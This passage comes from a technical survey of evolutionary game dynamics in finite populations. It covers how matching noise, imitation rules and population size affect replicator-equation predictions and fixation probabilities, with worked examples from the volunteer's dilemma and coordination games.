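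If players copy anyone who earned more, however small the difference, then at x = 1/2 volunteers switch in three quarters of the comparisons and abstainers in one quarter. Volunteering therefore declines until (1 − x)² = 1/2, at x = 0.293, and the chance that a group has no volunteer rises from 0.125 to 0.354. If players instead compare their average payoffs over several groups, the rest point moves towards 1/2, though not steadily.

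| Groups met before revising | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of volunteers at rest | 0.293 | 0.459 | 0.546 | 0.484 | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.5 |

With three groups, the error changes sign because a single group without a volunteer lowers an abstainer's average to 2.67, below the volunteer's 3. The population is already infinite in every column, so adding people would not reduce the noise in a comparison between two individuals.

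### A vote that expected payoffs would freeze

Realised payoffs can also change a population that would stay the same under expected payoffs. Fontanari's example is the n-player majority-vote game from *N-player game formulation of the majority-vote model of opinion dynamics* (Soares and Fontanari, 2024). Each player holds one of two opinions and earns more if hers is the majority opinion in a randomly chosen group. Fontanari remarks that expected payoffs in this game are identical, so a rule based on them would keep the population in its initial state.

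That is true only if the population is evenly split and ties favour neither opinion. Suppose players meet in groups of four and get 1 for being in the majority, 0 for being in the minority, and either with equal probability in a tie. If 52% of the population holds the first opinion, the expected payoff is 0.710 for those players and 0.665 for the others, so expected payoffs do move the population.

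At an even split, however, both opinions have the same expected payoff. Many individuals have still just lost a vote, and they copy winners. Chance soon gives one opinion a small lead, which grows because that opinion now has the higher expected payoff. In Soares and Fontanari's simulations with groups of four, an evenly split population of 200 took about 11 time units to become unanimous, and one of 3,200 took about 16. Each person gets an average of one chance to revise per time unit.

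### Copying the strategy that did better on average

In many economic models, players compare the average payoffs of strategies instead of two individuals' payoffs. They play a number of rounds, learn how each strategy did, and then revise. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, ask when a large but finite number of rounds gives nearly the same result as infinitely many.

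The probability of moving from one population state to another depends on the average payoffs that players observe. If this probability is a continuous function of those payoffs at their expected values, for every pair of states, then the transition probabilities converge as the number of rounds grows. The long-run distribution over states also converges, provided that the infinite-round model has only one such distribution. Without mutation, the probabilities that each strategy takes over converge too.

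The rule "copy whichever strategy did better" is discontinuous where the two strategies tie. Ellison and colleagues illustrate a problem this can cause, using a population of three people who play a two-player game. In each round, two of them play and the third earns nothing.

| Payoff to | Against strategy 1 | Against strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 6 |

After the last round, everyone adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff, or strategy 2 in a tie. Each person then switches by mistake with a small probability.

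If one person uses strategy 1, both strategies have an expected payoff of 8/3. With infinitely many rounds they tie exactly, and everyone adopts strategy 2. With any large finite number of rounds, strategy 1 comes out ahead by luck about half the time. A population that uses strategy 2 can therefore switch to strategy 1 after one mistake and some luck, but switching back takes two simultaneous mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time on strategy 1. In the infinite-round model, switching takes two mistakes in either direction, and the population spends half its time on each strategy.

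A smoother rule closes this gap, although more rounds do not. Ellison and colleagues let players adopt strategy 1 if its lead exceeds a random threshold, normally distributed around zero. After an exact tie, the population then moves in each direction half the time, as it does by chance when the number of rounds is large, and the two long-run distributions agree in the limit.

The counterexample needs an exact tie, so almost any change to the payoffs removes it, but a small change may take many rounds to have much effect. If the 6 becomes 6.1, strategy 2 has the higher expected payoff when one person uses strategy 1, yet strategy 1 still has a 5% chance of coming out ahead after about 45,000 rounds.

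### Rare mutations or many rounds

The best-known reversal involves a coordination game with two equilibria. The *efficient* one pays everybody the most, and the *risk-dominant* one uses the strategy that earns more against someone who picks each option half the time. In 1993 Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed that, with expected payoffs and very rare mutations, a population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In 1996 Robson and Vega-Redondo replaced expected payoffs with payoffs from a finite number of random pairings and got the efficient equilibrium instead.

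An example that Ellison and colleagues take from Robson and Vega-Redondo shows why. The efficient strategy earns √3, about 1.73, against itself and nothing against the other strategy. The safe strategy always earns 1. After each period everyone adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff, and then mutations occur. In a population of 100, these are the smallest numbers of simultaneous mutations that can move everybody from one strategy to the other:

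| Rounds per period | From safe to efficient | From efficient to safe |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | 59 | 42 |
| Any finite number | 2 | 30 |

With random pairings, two mutants who happen to meet in every round earn 1.73 each, and everyone copies them. If there are infinitely many rounds, however, they meet in only one round out of 99 on average, so they earn far less than players using the safe strategy.

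The chance that the two mutants meet in all m rounds is 1/99ᵐ, which shrinks as m grows but does not depend on the mutation rate. If mutations become rare while m stays fixed, two mutations and a lucky draw eventually become far more likely than thirty mutations, and the efficient equilibrium is selected. If m goes to infinity first, the chance of such a draw goes to zero, and the comparison is between 59 mutations and 42. The two results are therefore consistent. The irrational payoff rules out ties in this example, so for any fixed mutation rate the continuity condition holds, and enough rounds bring the population close to the infinite-round prediction.

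The relevant order depends on the numbers. With one round per period and a mutation rate of 1%, a population of 100 leaves the safe equilibrium about once in 270 periods. With infinitely many rounds, leaving the efficient equilibrium takes 42 simultaneous mutations, which occur less than once in 10⁵⁵ periods. A population that starts there will in practice stay there, regardless of the theorem's long-run prediction.

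The reversal also occurs in larger groups. *Stochastic stability in three-player games*, by Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski, considers a stag hunt in which three hunters earn 2 each if all of them pursue the stag, while a hare hunter always earns 1. In a large population with random groups, three mutants who meet can start a switch to stag hunting, but more than a fifth of the population must mutate to reverse it. Stag hunting therefore prevails when mutations are rare. In a population of only three people, one defector is enough to end the hunt, and hare hunting prevails.

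The problem doesn't arise under smooth imitation rules. Ellison and colleagues prove that the order of the two limits doesn't matter for a class of these rules that includes the Moran process. Under these rules, a single mutant of either type can take over with or without matching noise, so extra rounds change the probability of a takeover but not whether it is possible.

### What a larger population changes

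In a large population, a strategy's average payoff comes from many pairings, so luck might average out within a single round. Miękisz shows in *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* that whether this makes the expected-payoff prediction hold depends on how many people revise at once.

If only one person revises at a time, a lucky draw changes only one player's strategy, so the efficient strategy needs a long run of such draws to spread. For a small, fixed mutation rate and a large enough population, nearly everyone uses the risk-dominant strategy, as Kandori, Mailath and Rob predict. The same holds if each person revises independently with a low enough probability.

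If all players revise at the same time, one favorable random matching can switch the whole population to the efficient strategy, and the efficient equilibrium prevails even as the population grows. Miękisz states this for every mutation rate below 1, but it can hold only for small rates. If half the players mutate in each period, the next payoff comparison starts from an even split. The risk-dominant strategy usually earns more there in a large population, so nearly everyone adopts it.

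Molzon's *Large Population Limits for Evolutionary Dynamics with Random Matching* also describes a mismatch that persists as the population grows, for a class of two-player games in the Kandori, Mailath and Rob model. Modellers therefore can't always ignore matching noise just because the population is large.

Very small populations cause another reversal. Suppose two efficient players earn 10 each, two safe players earn 5 each, and in a mixed pair the safe player earns 9 and the efficient player earns nothing. In a population of ten, a single safe mutant earns 9, while the other nine players average 8.89 because one of them is paired with the mutant. One mutation can therefore end the efficient equilibrium, but it takes two to restore it. Miękisz shows that the risk-dominant strategy then prevails even with random pairings.

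### When competitors play each other

The cancellation under a linear rule requires that the two players who compare payoffs have met separate random groups. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, study what happens if they also play each other. When each player has k randomly chosen partners, k has no effect on the replicator equation. If one of the k partners is always the player with whom they compare payoffs, the equilibrium shifts even in an infinite population.

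Their example is the two-player snowdrift game, in which cooperators share the cost c of a benefit b that both players receive. The usual equilibrium share of cooperators is 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c). When competitors meet, the share falls to 1 − r(k + 1)/(k − 1), because cooperators directly help the player they are about to be compared with. With k = 4, cooperation falls from 70% to 50% when r = 0.3 and disappears once r reaches 0.6.

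The same happens in the volunteer's dilemma. If a volunteer and an abstainer share one of their k groups, the abstainer always earns 1 more in that group. Under the linear rule, volunteering and abstaining then balance when (1 − x)² = k/[4(k − 1)], which gives x = 0.423 for four groups and 0.293 for two. With one group there is no balance, and volunteering dies out, as it does in a population of only three people.

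Hauert and Miękisz also simulated a two-player stag hunt among 100 people with four partners each, in which a successful stag hunter earns 1 and a hare hunter earns a. Players nearly always copied whoever had earned more. When competitors did not have to meet, the population mostly hunted stag if a was below 1/2. When they did have to meet, it mostly hunted stag only if a was below 1/4, and it divided its time equally between the two equilibria if a was between 1/4 and 1/2. The formal analysis in the limit of vanishing error rates gives the same thresholds under both sampling schemes, because it counts only errors and treats lucky draws with probabilities of order 1/N² and 1/N³ alike. Hauert and Miękisz call this limit "fickle" and doubt its relevance for modelling.

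### Checking the revision rule

How much matching noise matters depends on how the revision rule responds to payoff differences. If the response is linear over every difference that can occur, a modeller can safely use expected payoffs in a large population even when players meet only one group before revising, provided that competitors don't share groups. A rule that is linear only up to a cap doesn't meet this condition if realised payoffs can exceed the cap. The argument also doesn't cover shocks that hit everybody at once, since they don't average out across people. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) finds that such shocks can produce stable cycles among three strategies, which cannot occur without noise.

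Reproduction in proportion to payoff can look linear when it isn't. In *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006) let only s random pairs play between reproduction events in a Moran process. If s = 1 and both players use the same strategy, that strategy earns the entire payoff and is certain to reproduce, however small the payoff is. A strategy's payoff against itself therefore doesn't affect the dynamics. With 100 individuals, about ten pairings were enough to restore the expected-payoff result in one game, but a stag hunt needed about a hundred.

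For a smooth but curved rule, the error depends on the intensity of selection, β. A common choice is to copy another person with probability 1/[1 + exp(−βd)], where d is that person's payoff lead. In the volunteer's dilemma with one group per revision, the rest point is 0.499 for β = 0.1 and 0.419 for β = 1. With ten groups per revision, the rest point for β = 1 returns to 0.499. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses this rule for repeated two-player games and finds that increasing the number of chosen co-players from 1 to 100 has essentially no effect on the results. The payoffs in those games are already averages over infinitely many rounds with the same partner, so luck comes mainly from which partner a player gets.

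If the rule is discontinuous, the modeller should look for population states in which the expected payoffs tie or nearly tie, and check how many people can revise at once. In the volunteer's dilemma, whether ties occur depends on the sampling rule. With replacement, the strategies tie when half the population volunteers. Without replacement, a tie would require (N − 1)(N − 2) = 4j(j − 1), where j is the number of other abstainers an abstainer can meet. This equation has no whole-number solution for any population of three or more. "Copy whichever strategy did better on average" therefore satisfies the continuity condition in the finite game, although it appears to fail under the binomial formula.

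## Deriving the replicator equation from a finite population

The replicator equation is deterministic and does not include the population size, N. To apply it to a real population, a modeller must specify how individuals change strategy and show that the resulting dynamics approach the equation as N grows. The derivation is short and also gives the size of the random fluctuations that the equation omits. Some rules for changing strategy lead to a different equation, and those that lead to the same one can produce different amounts of noise.

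### From one comparison to a differential equation

Suppose that i of N people volunteer, so x = i/N. At each step, one randomly chosen person compares her payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a review that shares its title with Sandholm's, describe a linear rule for what happens next. She adopts the role model's strategy with probability

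1/2 + (w/2) × (role model's payoff − her own payoff) / D.

Here D is the largest possible payoff difference, and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. If w is 0, she ignores payoffs and tosses a coin to decide whether to copy. Even if w is 1, she sometimes copies a person who is doing slightly worse. The payoffs are expected payoffs.

The number of volunteers changes only if the two people use different strategies. The chance that an abstainer compares herself with a volunteer is x(1 − x), and so is the chance of the reverse. (This lets a person draw herself as role model. Excluding that case multiplies both chances by N/(N − 1).) The probabilities that the number of volunteers rises or falls by one are therefore

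T⁺ = x(1 − x) × [1/2 + (w/2)(V − A)/D]

T⁻ = x(1 − x) × [1/2 − (w/2)(V − A)/D],

where V and A are the expected payoffs of volunteers and abstainers at x.

Each change moves x by 1/N, so the mean change in one step is

(T⁺ − T⁻)/N = (w/D) × x(1 − x)(V − A)/N.

The mean squared change is (T⁺ + T⁻)/N², which equals x(1 − x)/N², so the variance is at most that.

Now let N steps make up one unit of time, so that each person gets one chance to revise per unit on average. A short interval of length Δt contains NΔt steps. The mean changes add up to (w/D) × x(1 − x)(V − A)Δt, from which N has disappeared. The variances add up to at most x(1 − x)Δt/N, which goes to zero as N grows. Only the mean motion survives:

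dx/dt = (w/D) × x(1 − x)[V(x) − A(x)].

This is the replicator equation, slowed by the constant factor w/D. In a larger population, the steps are smaller but there are more of them. N steps of size 1/N add up to 1 if they all go in the same direction, but typically to only about 1/√N if their directions are random.

### The noise around one half

The same calculation shows how far the share of volunteers moves from 1/2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where D = 3. We assume selection is at full strength, w = 1.

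If x is a small distance y above 1/2, then V − A is close to −4y and x(1 − x) is close to 1/4, so the drift is about −y/3. This pull towards 1/2 reduces the variance of x at a rate of two thirds of its current value per unit of time. Random copying adds variance at a rate of 1/(4N). The two effects balance at a variance of

[1/(4N)] / (2/3) = 3/(8N).

The typical deviation is therefore √(3/(8N)), which is 0.061 (about 6 people) in a population of 100 and 0.0061 (about 61 people) in a population of 10,000.

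As an earlier section showed, drawing groups without replacement moves the balance point for 100 people from 0.5 to 0.4925. That shift is an eighth of the typical deviation, so in this game ignoring the noise causes a larger error than leaving the payoffs uncorrected. The payoff correction can matter more in games where it reverses which strategy earns more.

The size of the noise depends on the copying rule, even among rules that lead to the same equation. Under Fontanari's rule from the previous section, people copy only someone who has just earned more, and this gives the equation above with w = 1. But near the balance point, a comparison between a volunteer and an abstainer leads to a switch a quarter of the time, versus half under the linear rule. The typical deviation falls to √(3/(16N)), or 0.043 for 100 people.

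If players know the expected payoffs and copy only people whose strategy has the higher expected payoff, the replicator equation is still the same, but every switch moves the population towards the balance. In a population of 100, the number of volunteers ends up alternating between 49 and 50. So a modeller can't work out how much a population will fluctuate from the replicator equation alone.

### Which rule gives which equation

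Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (2005), derived the standard replicator equation from the linear rule and a different one from the Moran process. In the Moran process, a volunteer's fitness is 1 − w + wV and an abstainer's is 1 − w + wA. The probability that a volunteer produces the next offspring is x times a volunteer's fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. The difference T⁺ − T⁻ therefore has that average in its denominator, which gives the *adjusted replicator equation*, in which a strategy's growth depends on its advantage relative to average fitness.

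Hauert and McAvoy treat n-player games under both the Moran process and the *Fermi rule*. The Fermi rule uses the copying probability from the previous section, 1/[1 + exp(−wd)], where d is the payoff lead and w is the strength of selection. Under this rule, w can be any positive number. In the table, P is the population's average payoff, and the last column gives the typical deviation from 1/2 in the volunteer's dilemma with 100 people and w = 1, calculated as before.

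| Rule | dx/dt | Equation | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear imitation | x(1 − x) × w(V − A)/D | Standard | 0.061 |
| Moran process | x(1 − x) × w(V − A)/(1 − w + wP) | Adjusted | 0.087 |
| Fermi rule | x(1 − x) × tanh[w(V − A)/2] | Neither | 0.050 |

With expected payoffs and two strategies in a single population, all three equations move x in the same direction and have the same rest points, but they differ in speed. Near x = 1/2, the average payoff in the volunteer's dilemma is 3, which equals D, so the first two equations are almost identical. If only 1% volunteer, the average payoff is about 0.11. The Moran equation divides by this average, so volunteers multiply about 27 times as fast as under linear imitation.

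*Replicator Dynamics as the Large Population Limit of a Discrete Moran Process* (Morandotti and Orlando, 2025) shows that adding a constant to every payoff leaves the standard equation unchanged. The constant slows the adjusted equation, because the same advantage is then a smaller fraction of the average payoff.

If each player comes from a separate population, as in Nash's mass-action story, the standard and adjusted equations can differ in their long-run outcomes as well as their speed. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Under the standard equation, the shares of heads in the two populations circle the equilibrium forever. Under the adjusted equation with positive payoffs, they spiral into it. The adjusted equation divides each population's rates of change by that population's average payoff,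 so the losing population adapts faster than the winning one.

The Fermi rule behaves like the linear rule when wd is small, but its response levels off for large payoff differences. Fontanari points out that no nonlinear function of the payoff difference reproduces the replicator equation. The consequences are mild in the table's setting but larger when players compare payoffs from only a few groups, which moves the rest point, as the previous section showed. With three or more strategies, a different path can also lead to a different stable state.

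*Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, by Michel Benaïm and Jörgen Weibull, derives both the standard and the adjusted equation from one kind of imitation, so the adjusted equation does not require biological reproduction. A person compares her payoff with a randomly drawn aspiration level and, if her payoff is lower, copies a random member of the population without knowing what that person earns. In the volunteer's dilemma, suppose aspirations are spread evenly between 0 and 4. A volunteer is then dissatisfied with probability 1/4 and an abstainer with probability 1 − A/4, and the standard equation follows with D = 4. If the range of aspirations is instead proportional to the population's average payoff, the adjusted equation follows.

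Other rules lead further away. Suppose each person observes the payoff of every strategy with some error and picks the one that looks best. With a common choice of error distribution, she volunteers with probability 1/[1 + exp(−β(V − A))], where a larger β means smaller errors, and the limit is

dx/dt = 1/[1 + exp(−β(V − A))] − x.

In groups of three, this equation also comes to rest at 1/2, but only because the equilibrium share happens to be 1/2. In groups of two, the replicator equation gives a share of 3/4, while this equation with β = 1 gives 0.62. A derivation from a finite population therefore supports the replicator equation only if the copying rule leads to it.

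### How likely the population is to stray

Early errors can grow, so showing that the variance vanishes over a short interval does not quite prove that the whole path stays close to the solution. Benaïm and Weibull prove that the path does stay close over any fixed length of time, and they bound the probability that it doesn't.

Their model has one population of N people for each player's role, or a single population if the game is symmetric. Time moves in steps of length 1/N, and at each step one randomly drawn person may change strategy. The switching probabilities must be continuous functions of the current population state and may not depend on the date or on N. The drift must also be *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that, for some constant L, the drifts in two states never differ by more than L times the distance between the states. This excludes the rule "always switch to a best reply",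 whose drift jumps where two strategies tie. Benaïm and Weibull also show that people can revise at random moments rather than at fixed steps.

Start the population and the equation in the same state. For any margin ε, any time T and any large enough N, the probability that some share strays from the solution by ε or more before time T is at most

2m × exp(−ε²cN), with c = exp(−2LT) / [8T(√2 + F)²].

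Here F is the greatest length of the drift vector and, in a single population, m is the number of strategies minus one. For a given margin and time, the probability falls exponentially as N grows.

The bound proves convergence but greatly overestimates how many people a model needs. In the volunteer's dilemma under the linear rule with w = 1, L is 1 and F is 0.118. The bound then requires about 51,000 people to guarantee with 95% probability that the share of volunteers stays within 0.1 of the solution for one unit of time, and about 34 trillion for ten units. With 1,000 people, however, the typical deviation around 1/2 is 0.019, so an error of 0.1 would be about five times the typical size.

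The bound is so conservative because it covers every starting state and allows errors to grow at the fastest possible rate the whole time. Errors near 1/2 shrink in the volunteer's dilemma, but some games amplify them. In the earlier coordination game, an even split lasts under the replicator equation, but in a finite population a small majority soon appears by chance and imitation enlarges it. Under the linear rule, the variance after time t is approximately (eᵗ − 1)/(4N) while the deviations are still small. Keeping the typical deviation down to 0.05 after ten units of time therefore requires about 2.2 million people, compared with about 150 in the volunteer's dilemma. The required N depends on whether nearby solutions of the equation converge or diverge, as well as on T.

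The requirement that switching probabilities not depend on N is awkward for payoffs from groups drawn without replacement, since those change slightly with N. An older theorem by Thomas Kurtz covers them. Grassi (2026), in *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games*, sets out its three conditions:

- As N grows, the expected change per unit of time approaches a Lipschitz continuous drift, uniformly over all states.
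- The expected total distance moved per unit of time stays bounded.
- Jumps larger than some size that shrinks to zero contribute nothing in the limit.

These conditions guarantee the convergence over a fixed time described in the first section, but the theorem gives no bound for a particular N.

The last condition excludes models in which a whole generation changes at once. Traulsen and Hauert describe the best known of these, the *Wright–Fisher process*, in which N new individuals replace the entire population and inherit strategies in proportion to fitness. If fitness equals payoff in the volunteer's dilemma, a large population with 1% volunteers has about 28% in the next generation. No differential equation describes such a jump, however large N is. The process resembles the Moran process only if selection is weak enough that the population changes little from one generation to the next.

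### When selection weakens as the population grows

So far, w has stayed fixed while N grew, and in that case the Moran process leads to the adjusted equation. To get the standard one, w has to shrink so that everyone's fitness approaches 1 and the denominator drops out. But weaker selection also makes the drift smaller relative to the noise. Morandotti and Orlando work out how w, N and the length of a time step, τ, must change together.

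In one step of the Moran process, the change in x has mean of order w/N and variance of order 1/N². One unit of time contains 1/τ steps, so the drift per unit of time is of order w/(Nτ) and the variance is of order 1/(N²τ). To obtain the replicator equation, the drift must approach a nonzero constant and the variance must vanish. Morandotti and Orlando let N grow like τ^(−α) and w shrink like τ^β, with both exponents positive, and find that the replicator equation requires α + β = 1 and α > 1/2.

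| Exponents | Drift per unit of time | Variance per unit of time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| α + β = 1, α > 1/2 | Constant | Vanishes | Replicator equation |
| α + β > 1, α > 1/2 | Vanishes | Vanishes | Nothing changes |
| α + β < 1 | Grows without limit | Depends on α | None until the unit of time is shortened |
| α = β = 1/2 | Constant | Constant | Equation with a random term |

If α + β = 1 but α is below 1/2, the variance per unit of time grows without limit and chance swamps selection.

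In plainer terms, a time step must be proportional to w/N, and wN must grow without limit. Selection may weaken as the population grows, but more slowly than 1/N. The volunteer's dilemma shows what is at stake. The typical deviation from 1/2 under the Moran process is √[(1 + 2w)/(4wN)], which gives these values:

| Selection strength | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0.087 | 0.0087 | 0.0009 |
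| w = 1/√N | 0.173 | 0.050 | 0.016 |

If w = 1/N, the formula gives a deviation of about 0.5 for every large N. The formula isn't reliable for deviations that large, but it shows that the population no longer stays near 1/2 and that increasing N doesn't change this. Many results on fixation assume that wN is small, so they apply to populations that the replicator equation describes poorly.

Weak selection also takes longer to act. With w = 1/√N and 10,000 people, one unit of time in the limiting equation corresponds to a million steps, during which the population replaces itself about a hundred times.

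The proof follows the probability distribution over population states rather than individual paths, and shows that the replicator equation transports this distribution in the limit. The starting state can therefore be random too. The proof leaves error terms of order 1/N, w and 1/(wN). The first comes from individuals not playing against themselves, the second from the difference between the adjusted and standard equations, and the third from noise. Choosing w = 1/√N makes the last two equally small. Weakening selection further reduces the second but increases the third. Morandotti and Orlando use payoffs from two-player games, but the argument should carry over to groups of any fixed size, since payoffs with and without replacement differ only by a term of order 1/N.

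### Equilibria in place of paths

A modeller may care less about the path than about whether an equilibrium of the infinite model is still roughly an equilibrium among N people. Grassi proves a result of this kind for games in which each player has her own changing state. In one example, the players are mobile devices, their states are battery levels, and they choose how much power to transmit with. More power sends data faster but drains the battery and interferes with other devices.

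In a stationary equilibrium of the infinite model, a fixed share of the population follows each policy, and nobody would gain by switching. Grassi assigns these policies to N players in proportions within 1/N of the equilibrium shares. For any ε above zero, there is a population size beyond which no player can gain more than ε by switching. The proof relies on bounded, continuous rewards and on players discounting the future. As N grows, the distribution of states and actions and the payoff from every policy approach those of the infinite model. Since no policy beats the equilibrium ones in the limit, none can beat them by much in a large population. The theorem does not give the population size needed for a given ε.

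Grassi uses simulations of the battery model to measure how closely a finite population follows the infinite model over time. Across 20 population sizes from 100 to 10,000, with five runs at each size, the errors shrink roughly like 1/√N.

A population may move away from an equilibrium "to within ε" even when ε is small. In the coordination game, for example, an even split is not an exact equilibrium in a finite population, as an earlier section explained. But a player who switches gains only 1/(N − 1), or about 0.01 for 100 people. The even split is therefore an equilibrium to within a small ε, yet imitation drives the population away from it.

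### Finite groups in an infinite population

In every limit so far, the effects of finite size disappear together. Christian Hilbe's *Local Replicator Dynamics* (2011) separates them. Its population is infinite, so the strategies' shares change without noise, but individuals interact and reproduce in random groups of finite size. We write g for the size of these groups, to distinguish it from the number of players in the game.

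The derivation again compares two people with different strategies, but now they belong to the same local group. In a two-player game, each of them plays against all g − 1 others in the group. One of those opponents is the person she is competing with, and the other g − 2 are a random sample from the infinite population. Let b be the payoff to the first strategy against the second, and c the payoff to the second against the first. The first strategy's expected lead is then

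[(g − 2)/(g − 1)] × (its usual lead) + (b − c)/(g − 1).

Replacing the usual lead in the replicator equation with this expression gives the local version, which is still a replicator equation but with altered payoffs. The added term rewards a strategy for beating its rival directly, which is the spite effect from the section on sampling. In groups of two, only that term remains. Hauert and Miękisz obtained the same local equation for people who each have g − 1 partners and compare payoffs with one of them.

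The reasoning extends to the volunteer's dilemma if random trios form within each local group. An abstainer who competes with a volunteer has that volunteer as a co-player in some trios and then earns 4. In the remaining trios, which make up a fraction (g − 3)/(g − 1) of the total, both co-players are random draws. The two strategies earn the same if

(1 − x)² = (g − 1) / [4(g − 3)].

| Local group size g | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 | Infinite |
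|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of volunteers at rest | 0.134 | 0.433 | 0.471 | 0.495 | 0.5 |

The values for groups of four and ten equal the stable probabilities of volunteering in populations of four and ten under Schaffer's finite-population definition. A deterministic equation for an infinite population therefore reproduces a result for very small populations. The same is true in the public goods game. With five-player games, local groups of 20 and a return of r = 6, free riding takes over the infinite population, as it does under the hypergeometric payoffs for a population of 20.

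For two-player games, Hilbe also linked the local equation to the Moran process under weak selection. A single mutant in a population of size g has a fixation probability above 1/g if and only if its strategy grows under the local equation when one third of the population plays it.

Local groups of this kind are plausible where animals compete for places in a small patch before their offspring disperse, or where employees copy colleagues in the same office. The ordinary replicator equation can then be inaccurate even if the total population is in the millions, because its accuracy depends on how many others each individual plays with and competes against.

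## How long the replicator equation stays a good guide

The convergence theorems of the previous section cover only a fixed span of time, and a finite population without mutation eventually loses all but one strategy. How long the replicator equation's mix of strategies remains a good prediction depends on how long that loss takes.

### Which strategy takes over

For the Moran process there is an exact formula for the probability that a strategy takes over. Let F(i) be the probability that volunteers eventually make up the whole population if there are i of them now. Traulsen and Hauert derive the formula from the fact that F(i) must equal the average of F over the states the population can reach in one step. If T⁺ and T⁻ are the probabilities that the number of volunteers rises or falls by one, this gives

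T⁺ × [F(i + 1) − F(i)] = T⁻ × [F(i) − F(i − 1)].

Each increase in F is therefore r(i) = T⁻/T⁺ times the one before it. In the Moran process, r(i) is simply an abstainer's fitness divided by a volunteer's. Write R(j) for the product r(1)r(2)…r(j), with R(0) = 1. The increases must add up to 1, so

F(i) = [R(0) + R(1) + … + R(i − 1)] / [R(0) + R(1) + … + R(N − 1)].

If payoffs don't affect fitness, every R(j) is 1 and F(i) is i/N.

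In the volunteer's dilemma, if fitness equals payoff and groups are drawn without replacement, the ratio r(i) is 4i(2N − 3 − i)/[3(N − 1)(N − 2)]. In a population of ten, a single volunteer takes over with probability 0.34, and five volunteers take over with probability 0.59. In a population of 100, a single volunteer takes over with probability 0.97.

So volunteers nearly always win in the larger population, although the equation predicts that the population will settle at an even split. The reason is obvious from the form the formula takes for large populations, but not from the exact formula.

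### The fitness potential

*Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (Chalub and Souza, 2026) uses a *fitness potential*, a function of x whose slope is minus the fitness advantage of the first strategy. We call it U because V already stands for a volunteer's payoff. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)U′(x), so the population always moves downhill on the graph of U, and a stable mix lies at the bottom of a valley.

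A volunteer's advantage is 4(1 − x)² − 1, and adding it up from 0 to x gives

U(x) = x − (4/3)[1 − (1 − x)³].

The graph starts at 0, falls to −2/3 at x = 1/2 and rises to −1/3 at x = 1. To leave the valley, the population needs a run of luck. The climb to "everyone abstains" is 2/3, but the climb to "everyone volunteers" is only 1/3, because a rare volunteer has an advantage of 3, which makes volunteering hard to eliminate, while a rare abstainer has an advantage of only 1.

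If w is the strength of selection, the fixation probability from a share x is approximately

∫₀ˣ exp[wN·U(s)] ds / ∫₀¹ exp[wN·U(s)] ds.

The error is of order Nw², so selection must weaken faster than 1/√N for the approximation to become exact. When wN is large, nearly all of both integrals comes from near x = 0, where U is highest in this game, so the ratio is close to 1 unless x is very small. Starting from an even split, volunteers take over about 90% of the time when wN is 10 and 99.99% of the time when it is 30.

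Stronger selection requires replacing payoffs with their logarithms. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) sets fitness equal to payoff in two-player games and finds that the outcome in large populations depends on the average logarithm of each strategy's payoff. Using logarithms in the volunteer's dilemma moves the right-hand end of the graph from −0.333 to −0.326, so volunteers still win.

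The height of that end can also be calculated from the payoff table as minus the average of the gains from volunteering, which are 3, −1 and −1. Gokhale and Traulsen give the corresponding rule for large populations under weak selection. A single user of one strategy is more likely to take over than a single user of the other if the first strategy's gains add up to more than zero. The gains from volunteering add up to 1, so volunteering meets this condition.

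### A test of compatibility

Chalub and Souza ask when the replicator equation and the Moran process agree on the final outcome. They call the two models *compatible* if, as wN grows, the fixation probability approaches the same limit for all starting points that the equation sends to the same resting state. That limit must be 0 if the resting state is x = 0, 1 if it is x = 1, and strictly between 0 and 1 if it is a mix. The idea is that after a population spends a long time at a mix, its starting point should no longer matter, and it should have a real chance of ending at either x = 0 or x = 1.

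Two-player coordination games pass the test, as do games in which one strategy always does better. A game with a single stable mix of strategies passes only if the potential has exactly the same value at both ends. Otherwise, the end with the lower value becomes the certain outcome as the population grows.

For the two-player hawk-dove game, the potential is a parabola centred on the mix that the replicator equation predicts, so it is equal at "all doves" and "all hawks" only if that mix is half hawks and half doves. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 5, the equation predicts 40% hawks. The potential is then 0 at "all doves" and 1/4 at "all hawks", so a large population eventually consists entirely of doves. In two-player games of this kind, the strategy that is more common in the predicted mix always takes over.

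The volunteer's dilemma in groups of three fails the test even though its mix is half volunteers, because its payoffs are curved. With the same benefit and cost in groups of n, the right-hand end of the potential is at 1 − 4/n. Volunteering wins in groups of two or three, and abstaining wins in groups of five or more. In groups of four the two ends are level, so the game passes the test, although its mix is only 37% volunteers. In the limit, volunteers take over 25% of the time and abstainers 75%.

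Larger groups allow other compatible mixes. Chalub and Souza show that every mix between 1/n and 1 − 1/n is compatible with some game of at most n players. The number of players required grows without limit as the mix approaches 0 or 1.

But small changes can break an exact tie. If the benefit in groups of four is 4.1 instead of 4, the right-hand end drops to −0.025. At wN = 200, this raises the volunteers' chance of taking over from 25% to 98%. Rounding errors on a computer can also break a tie. Chalub and Souza give a symmetric four-player game in which an evenly split population must have a fixation probability of 1/2. When they coded the exact formula in the obvious way, the computed value approached zero as N grew, while the integral gave 1/2.

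### How long the mix lasts

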